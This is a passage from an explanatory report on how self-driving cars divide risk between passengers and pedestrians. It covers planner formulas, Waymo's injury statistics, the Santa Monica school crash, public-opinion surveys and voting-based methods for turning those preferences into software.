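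The discount can't reach 100 per cent, so the car never disregards a jaywalker completely. But the formula printed in 2022 has a flaw: it divides the total risk by the number of people to get the average, *J*_B, but doesn't divide the discount, *J*_R. With two people, each person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the average, so a discount of 0.6 leaves the jaywalker's risk with a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. These two terms then reward the planner for *increasing* the jaywalker's risk. With ten people, any discount above 0.1 has this effect. The equality and worst-off terms may counteract it, and dividing the discount by the number of people would remove it. The simulations left out responsibility, so they couldn't have revealed the problem.

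Even with a corrected formula, the case for a discount is weak. The women in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were both crossing where or when they shouldn't have been, so a discount would have applied to both. A discount can deter only people who know about it and make a calculated choice, not a small child or somebody who misjudges a gap. The software also can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker, an example Geisslinger and colleagues themselves raise. Using responsibility only to choose between options with practically the same harm would do less damage.

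### Passengers who agreed and pedestrians who didn't

A better argument for unequal weights is that passengers choose to ride in the car and benefit from the trip, while a pedestrian is exposed to its risks simply by using the street. This would justify counting the pedestrian's risk more heavily, as in the last column of the three-manoeuvre table. Evans and colleagues' 2023 version applies the idea more narrowly. It forbids the car from endangering people who had no part in creating a dilemma, since they may be unaware of the danger and may never have chosen to take part.

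The argument from consent is weaker for passengers who are children, or who can't drive and have no other way to get to hospital. Even an adult who accepts "the risks of the ride" hasn't agreed to a particular distribution of risk if the company doesn't publish it. Evans and colleagues also point out that passengers may expect a car they own or have hired to favour them to some degree. That expectation conflicts with the argument from consent, because it makes the decision to ride a reason to protect passengers more, not less.

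Consent seems a good reason not to increase a pedestrian's risk to make passengers more comfortable or save them a few seconds. It is a weaker reason to expose passengers to serious injury to spare someone outside the car a slight one. Giving moderate extra weight to people outside the car and limiting everyone's risk would reflect both points.

### From simulated streets to real ones

When TUM (2023) announced the Munich planner, its developers had validated it only in simulation and planned road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Tolksdorf and colleagues' evidence also comes from simulation. Simulation is a reasonable way to compare planners, since nobody could safely stage thousands of near-collisions with real pedestrians.

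But in both studies, the other road users didn't react to the car. Real pedestrians may start crossing when a car slows down, as in Wongpiromsarn's example. If a planner consistently gives pedestrians more room, they may learn to rely on it and step out more often, which could cancel part of the benefit. Simulations with pedestrians on fixed paths can't show whether this would happen or whether a discount for responsibility would stop it.

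## Injury rates of passengers and pedestrians in deployed cars

The published injury figures don't show driverless cars on public roads protecting their passengers at other people's expense. If the cars did this, injury rates compared with human driving should be much lower for passengers, but only somewhat lower or even higher for pedestrians. However, almost all of the figures come from one company, and they include very few pedestrian injuries.

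### Waymo's figures by type of road user

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
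|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo itself | about 13 | about 287 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death of anyone | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury to anyone | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

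The approximate counts follow from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying a standard Poisson calculation to those counts and treating the benchmark as exact. The figures amount to one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles for Waymo, compared with one every 2.9 million for human drivers.

The airbag row is the closest available measure of passenger safety. Federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so they don't show whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot. Airbags deploy even when the car is empty, so the many miles robotaxis drive without passengers don't distort this measure. The reductions in airbag deployments and pedestrian injuries are similar, and their intervals overlap. However, an airbag deployment isn't an injury, and the two rows mostly cover different kinds of crash, so the comparison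 could miss a modest bias towards passengers.

The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes that caused an injury, against a benchmark of 169, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. If cautious braking was shifting risk to people in the cars behind, it would show up in these crashes. But human drivers who follow too closely would produce the same pattern, and the published totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle.

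### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in each county. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The researchers use the vehicle rate because it is comparable to the rate in a robotaxi company's records.

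The researchers then adjust for location. Suppose human drivers injure pedestrians 0.8 times per million miles in a city centre and 0.1 times in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so that their average is 0.24. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.59. Comparing the fleet with the 0.24 average would make the fleet look worse than it is.

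The other adjustment accounts for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without it, the pedestrian benchmark would fall from 93 crashes to about 63, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 93 to 89 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities or for pedestrians, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

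Other differences are harder to correct. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is between Waymo's cars and existing traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

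The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and another driver swerves around it into a pedestrian, the collision isn't counted. The human benchmark omits such crashes too, but a fleet that caused them unusually often would look safer than it was.

### Why pedestrians need their own count

Pedestrian crashes make up only 9 per cent of the benchmark's injury crashes, so the total could fall even if pedestrian crashes rose sharply. If a fleet doubled them from 93 to 186 and cut all other injury crashes by 90 per cent, its total would still fall by 73 per cent. Pedestrian crashes make up about 4 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, so they fell by a larger percentage than the total did.

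Injury rates for less common types of crash, such as those involving pedestrians, take many miles to measure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers would have had. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 2.4 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 9 per cent chance of having none.

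By 56.7 million miles there was enough data to compare crash rates by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reductions as 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists and motorcyclists. The study passed peer review, but it is Waymo's own research. The newer figures, which cover almost five times the distance, are similar.

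The pedestrian figures still depend on a small number of crashes. By March 2026, Waymo had counted 6 pedestrian injury crashes against a benchmark of 81. Over the next 50.7 million miles, the count rose by 1 and the benchmark by 12. Five more crashes would lower the reduction from 93 to 87 per cent, which would still be large.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for them because it considers the mileage too low. If human drivers on the same streets killed a pedestrian once every 200 million miles, a figure assumed for illustration, they would be expected to kill 1.4 pedestrians over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 26 per cent chance of killing none over that distance, and the chance would fall to 5 per cent at about 600 million miles. Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries, but its published charts don't divide that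 category by road user.

### Evidence from insurers, academics and other operators

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under federal rules, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This makes crashes harder to hide, though Waymo still chose the benchmark.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The second comparison makes it unlikely that the age of human-driven cars explains much of Waymo's advantage. But Waymo took part in this study too, and the reported results don't separate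 pedestrians from other claimants.

The results for Waymo don't apply to every driverless car. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates of all severities in San Francisco. Waymo's rate over about a million driverless miles was below the paper's human benchmark, while Cruise's rate over about three quarters of a million was well above it. Crash counts over so few miles are weak evidence about pedestrian injuries in particular.

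Tesla's published figures mainly concern supervised driving, in which a person is supposed to correct the software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites 5.1 million miles per major collision with the software engaged, compared with 0.7 million for an American benchmark, and notes that industry comparisons of this kind generally use average drivers instead of matched fleets. Tesla's figures measure how a person and the software perform together, not how many pedestrians a driverless Tesla would injure. Regulators are separately examining whether its driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

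### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, past a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried between it and the tall SUV ahead to cross the road. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

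This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's fast reaction cut the energy of the impact by more than four fifths.

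Waymo didn't name the model in its statement, but its established model is NIEON, which simulates an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's software in simulations of 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. They also explain that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the car it is compared with. If Waymo used it for the Santa Monica crash, the simulated human was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared, and Koopman's objection to judging a car only by its reaction would apply.

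NHTSA is investigating the car's speed. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it seeks to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Driving slightly slower would probably have prevented the collision. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison reacts later and slows only from 17 to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. Starting from 10 mph, that driver would have hit her at under 3 mph, compared with the Waymo's 6 mph.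 The published speeds are approximate, but the car might also have missed her altogether if it had arrived slightly later, because she had run almost its full width when it hit her.

Driving past five queuing vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about three seconds longer. The car had no passengers, so the only thing to weigh against the girl's safety was a small delay to the car and any traffic behind it.

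In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot, and plenty of human drivers would have gone faster. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments earlier. This is possible but doesn't follow from the published facts, because a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 with gentle acceleration before it had to brake.

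As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA had not reached a conclusion. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

Waymo now has a model that could address the question of speed. Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology and introduced in June 2026, can also simulate how a careful driver anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict (Waymo, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention Santa Monica. Running the model on those last few seconds, from before the girl appeared, would be a much better test than the 14 mph comparison.

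### Why a low rate doesn't reveal the ranking

The pedestrian figures are fairly strong evidence that, whatever order of priority the software uses, pedestrians are much safer around Waymo's cars than they would be if average human drivers covered the same miles. Even at the upper end of the interval, Waymo's cars would have about 14 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers have 93.

But a car can achieve this through good sensors, quick braking and no risk of drunk driving, which protect people both inside and outside the car. It could still favour its passengers whenever their interests conflict with those of pedestrians. Suppose an unbiased planner would have had 3.5 pedestrian injury crashes over these miles, and a bias towards passengers doubled that to 7. The published record would be the same as it is now. Likewise, the principles for sharing risk described in the last section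 could lead to very different choices when a car is beside a lorry and a cyclist, without visibly changing injury rates.

To have an even chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in pedestrian injuries between two versions of the software, a company would need roughly 230 crashes that injure pedestrians with each version. At Waymo's current rate of these crashes, each version would have to drive about nine billion miles. Engineers could detect the same bias much sooner by replaying recorded encounters and measuring how much room each version leaves a cyclist when there is a lorry on the other side, or how fast it passes a queue of cars outside a school.

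## What people say they want the car to do

Engineers can replay recorded encounters to measure how a planner divides risk between a cyclist and the car's passengers, but they still need a reason to prefer one division to another. Researchers have looked for that reason by asking the public, usually with a dilemma in which somebody is certain to die. People favour saving more lives in almost every version. They also favour pedestrians over passengers, but this preference is weaker and depends on the wording of the question.

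### Approving of a car and buying one

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report six online surveys with a total of 1,928 American participants. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks whose users don't necessarily represent the population.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76 per cent thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, and just 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian. Respondents were judging by the number of lives saved rather than giving pedestrians priority.

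People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance, but on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it would protect them and 19 if it would sacrifice them to minimise casualties. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

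Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all the cars minimised casualties, yet each person gains by riding in one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems with laws, such as those requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren, but respondents mostly opposed a law here. Even when it would save ten pedestrians, average support was only about 40 out of 100. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it.

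A law requiring cars to minimise casualties might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. For example, if self-driving cars prevented 10,000 deaths a year and the law prevented another 20 (both figures are invented), a one-year delay would lead to as many deaths as the law prevented in 500 years. But the argument assumes that people would turn down a much safer car because of an event that almost none of them will ever experience. Survey respondents answered just after reading about that event, when no such car was on sale. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that the gap reflects public feeling about a brand-new issue and may not last.

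The purchase figures also apply less well to robotaxis than to private cars. Passengers who hail a Waymo don't choose its software, and they commit to one ride instead of years of driving their family around. Some might still avoid a company with a reputation for putting passengers second.

### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, asked visitors only what the car should do. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

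The website varied nine factors at once, including the number of characters, their age, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other factors. Since one group always lives and the other dies, the difference in probability of 0.49 for age means that visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. The preference for saving more lives was about as strong.

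The preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine, at 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest. Awad and colleagues consider both "too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates".

A split of 75 to 25 could arise if three quarters of visitors always chose the young, even if they valued a young life only slightly more than an old one. The split therefore doesn't show that visitors valued a young life three times as much. A cost function needs a number for how much each consideration matters, so the voting models that researchers later built on these data need further assumptions.

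Awad and colleagues calculated the pedestrian result only from scenes with no traffic signals where the choice was between pedestrians and passengers, because passengers can't cross against a red light. The result therefore doesn't show how visitors would weigh a passenger against a jaywalker.

The preference for sparing pedestrians is also less dependable than the others. About 70 per cent of the participants were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education, this preference was the only one that changed much. Reweighting can't correct for self-selection, because people who choose to play an online game about fatal crashes may answer differently from demographically similar people who don't.

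### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters based on people's answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. People from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger number of lives. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three clusters.

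Individual countries differed more. The Truth About Cars' *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice on the Bumper* (2018) reports that China favoured passengers most, by a wide margin, and Japan favoured pedestrians most. The United States mildly favoured passengers, while Israel and Canada were roughly neutral.

These positions may only be relative, though. Awad and colleagues standardised each country's scores against the average before comparing countries, so a country that slightly favours pedestrians can still fall on the passenger side of the scale. The American result is therefore poor evidence that Americans want cars to put passengers first.

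Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. The researchers estimated the effect of lawfulness by comparing pedestrians who crossed legally with pedestrians who crossed illegally, in scenes where no passengers were at risk. Fortune (2018) is therefore not quite accurate in describing respondents in countries such as Finland and Japan as more likely to hit wayward pedestrians than to sacrifice passengers who follow the rules. Japanese respondents can be hard on jaywalkers and still favour pedestrians over passengers more than respondents from any other country.

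### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray tested the effect of offering that option. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, and divided them at random into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, for example men or women, while the other could also choose to treat both lives equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9 per cent of the second chose equal treatment.

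In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the options. The first two described killing one group to save the other, while the third didn't mention killing and so sounded more attractive. They suggest that an equally accurate version of the third would have the car "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. On half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.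 Awad and colleagues attribute the drop to the new wording. Bigman and Gray also recruited the second study's participants differently, through Mechanical Turk, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

After judging 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine adjusted sliders to show how much each of nine factors should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting gave passengers and pedestrians equal weight. In the dilemmas, visitors had favoured executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they mostly treated the two equally. They still clearly favoured larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which could have influenced the final setting. However, the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved the slider in question.

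Both teams found that people most often treat passengers and pedestrians equally when given the option. Their results differ on age. About 80 per cent of the people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while people using the sliders tended to favour the young. Public opinion may not decide that question, since Germany's ethics commission rules out choices based on age.

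In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also used personal features. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. But Bigman and Gray class being a passenger or a pedestrian as a feature of the situation, so this result doesn't show that people would reject a car that distinguishes between the two.

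"Treat equally" is also too vague for a planner to follow. In the earlier example with three manoeuvres, giving both people's risks the same weight leads to A, while making the two risks equal leads to B. Either could count as equal treatment, and the survey answers don't show which one people meant.

### Choosing a position on the road

Planners rarely have to choose between two certain deaths, and critics of these surveys say that engineers should concentrate on preventing accidents. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022), Krügel and Uhl point out that this still leaves the ethical question of whether the car should minimise the probability of an accident or balance probability against severity. For example, a manoeuvre with a one in two chance of killing one person is more likely to cause an accident than a manoeuvre with a one in three chance of killing two, but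 its expected number of deaths is lower (0.50 against 0.67).

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a study of this choice with a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The instructions explained that a collision was very unlikely, that a smaller gap made one more likely, and that a collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision. The task resembles the earlier example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist. Google described a similar choice in a 2014 patent, in which a car moves away from a truck even if this brings it closer to a smaller vehicle.

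When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly midway between them. Based on the fitted trend, they moved it nearly 9 steps away from the fuller car when that car held five people and the other held one. They accepted a higher chance of a crash in exchange for a lower chance of the worst crash. When participants imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves, the shift was about 6.5 steps, but the difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant.

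Participants seem to have understood what they were giving up. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 per cent correctly said that the middle position gave the self-driving car the lowest chance of a collision.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when people face a small risk instead of certain death. This is plausible, but their study asked people where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents also approved of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves on board, and put themselves first only when asked about buying a car. A better test would ask people which of two cars they would rather own, one that always keeps to the middle or one that moves away from the fuller vehicle. People's perspective may also matter more in other settings, because experiments with forced dilemmas have found that the action people prefer depends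 on whose position they take.

The German study provides little direct evidence about pedestrians, because none appeared in its scenes. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They had no reason to allow for the cyclist's greater risk of injury, because every collision in the scenes killed everyone involved. If the injuries had been realistic, participants might well have moved the car further from the cyclist.

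*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared the risk preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority preferred something other than simply minimising the probability of an accident, and preferences were strikingly similar across cultures. The Moral Machine found more disagreement between cultures, perhaps because it asked different questions. Cultures seem to disagree more about age and status than about how to share the ordinary risks of traffic.

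### Virtual driving, injuries and defaults

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual-reality driving scene and had them choose whom to spare. Participants generally spared as many people as possible. Other features of the scene, including a pavement as a possible refuge and a condition that involved sacrificing oneself, had only a limited influence. Virtual reality makes the decision more vivid than a survey does, but participants still know they won't be hurt.

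*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected how many did so. This is a reason to be careful about applying results from dilemmas in which every collision is fatal to crashes in which the driver might only break a wrist.

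Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two studies with 1,638 people in which the consequences of the car's action were only probable or unknown. Participants preferred default actions. But in the Moral Machine, where visitors knew exactly who would die, staying on course was the weakest preference. People may give more weight to a default such as staying in the lane when they can't tell what swerving would achieve.

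### Which preferences survive a change of method

| Preference | Forced choice between deaths | Equal treatment offered | Position on the road under risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Still preferred | Car keeps further from the fuller vehicle |
| Young over old | Strong, but weaker in the Eastern cluster | Equality in one survey, the young in the other | Not tested |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Equality is the most common answer | Not tested |

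The most stable preference is for saving more people, but it seldom helps with most driving decisions. A typical encounter involves one pedestrian and a car with one or two people in it, or nobody. With one person on each side, visitors to the Moral Machine had a weak preference for saving the pedestrian, while the American respondents in Bonnefon and colleagues' second survey were reluctant to sacrifice the passenger. The two results needn't conflict, because the Moral Machine made visitors pick a victim, while the survey respondents judged a car that would kill its own passenger. But neither result is a good basis for giving one group's safety a much larger weight.

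How strongly people want to protect themselves depends even more on what they are asked. This wish was strong when they considered buying a car and barely visible when they chose a car's position on a road. Krügel and Uhl's 2025 results support the view that people care about more than the chance of a crash. But those results concern how to divide risk, so they can't show whether the purchase gap has closed.

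Experience could have changed opinions since the older surveys. Bonnefon and colleagues collected their responses in 2015, and Krügel and Uhl collected their German responses in 2021. At both times, hardly any participants could have ridden in a driverless car. Awad and colleagues expected that preferences might shift once real, identifiable people had died. In the cities Waymo serves, people now ride in its cars and encounter them on foot.

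Surveys in those cities could also ask how much delay people would accept to make someone else safer, a trade-off missing from the Moral Machine and from Bonnefon and colleagues' dilemmas. Without having to decide who should die, residents could say whether the empty car in Santa Monica should have taken three more seconds to pass the queue outside the school.

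## Putting public preferences into the software

Even if residents agreed that the car in Santa Monica should have slowed down, engineers would still have to turn that answer into software that works on other streets. They could collect people's choices, model how each person chooses, and let the models vote whenever the car faces a new case. They could also train a network on human driving, so that it picks up the priorities in the recordings, and then adjust those priorities with rewards and ratings. Companies already train cars on human driving, while voting remains a research prototype. (A rulebook needs neither, since its authors rank the goals themselves.)

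### From pairwise choices to a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a voting system from the Moral Machine's data. It has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each person's choices that can predict what they would choose in other cases.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
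4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to pick an option.

The car reaches the last step only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle the matter.

The team used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. A voter's model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

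Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model adds random variation to the scores. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(*s*ₓ − *s*_z), where *s* is the score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 point gives 84 per cent.

To combine the models, the team averaged the voters' weights. Here is an invented example with three voters and a car that must kill either one pedestrian or one passenger:

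| | Score if the pedestrian dies | Score if the passenger dies | Probability of sparing the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −3 | −2 | 84% |
| Ben | −3 | −2 | 84% |
| Cem | −1 | −4 | 0.1% |
| Averaged model | −2.33 | −2.67 | 37% |

The averaged model spares the passenger, but a full vote would spare the pedestrian, because the three voters' own probabilities of sparing the pedestrian average 56 per cent. Cem's strong preference counts for more when the software averages weights than when it counts votes.

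Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this happens with the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same option as a fuller simulated vote 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changes the choice. But both methods rely on the same models of the voters, so the figures don't show how often the system picks what the 1.3 million people would have chosen, which nobody knows.

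A test with artificial voters, whose true preferences the team knew, suggests that the individual models are the weaker part. With 30 choices per voter, the system found the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time, and with 100 choices, 92.4 per cent. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about 14 choices each. Many sets of the model's 23 weights will usually fit 14 answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, which lets the software use other people's answers to fill gaps in one person's.

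### Why the vote is quick

A car choosing among ten options has no time to work out how many voters hold each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. A property called swap-dominance makes this unnecessary. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* has at least as much support as the same ranking with the two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others and is therefore a winner under every common voting rule. The car only has to calculate ten scores and choose the option with the highest, and nobody has to decide which voting rule to use.

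The same shortcut keeps irrelevant options from changing the result, because the averaged model scores each option independently of the others. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, doesn't. Suppose half the voters rank five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Option *x* beats *y* by 6 points to 5. If *u* and *v* become impossible, *y* beats *x* by 3 points to 2, although no voter's ranking of the remaining options has changed. A car using the Borda count could therefore choose differently depending on whether it considered five manoeuvres or three.

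*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) gets the same winner from a simpler definition, in which one option dominates another if a majority prefers the first. But these proofs concern the averaged model's rankings, which can differ from the voters' own, as the example with Ana, Ben and Cem shows. The 2022 paper also leaves open whether voters could manipulate the result.

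### When a majority decides who is at risk

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part and don't represent the people near any particular car. A different group of voters could fix that. Some of the same researchers helped build a similar system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its few dozen voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A city could similarly recruit residents, including people who walk, cycle or use a wheelchair.

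Pedestrians could still lose to a majority who mostly drive. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed how averaging affects the minority in a population of two groups with different preferences. Suppose that 30 per cent of residents mostly walk, 70 per cent mostly drive, and the groups disagree about half of all choices. By their formulas, the walkers win 26 per cent of the disputes if everyone answers honestly. If the groups disagree about five sixths of all choices, the walkers have more at stake but win only 13 per cent.

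Dishonest answers make this worse. A majority that knows roughly what the other group will report can exaggerate its own preferences until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the voting settles into a state where neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Such a state exists in both examples, so the walkers' share falls to zero. Members of the majority don't have to conspire to do this if they know the group sizes and which way the average points.

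This simplified model assumes that everyone within a group agrees and that voters report their weights directly. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights, and they had little reason to lie because no car was going to use their answers. If a fleet did use them, carmakers and campaign groups would have a reason to organise to influence the results.

Other ways of combining votes also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one resident at random and using that person's weights for everybody gives the walkers a fair 30 per cent chance of having their preferences used, but a single draw could decide how every car in the city treats them.

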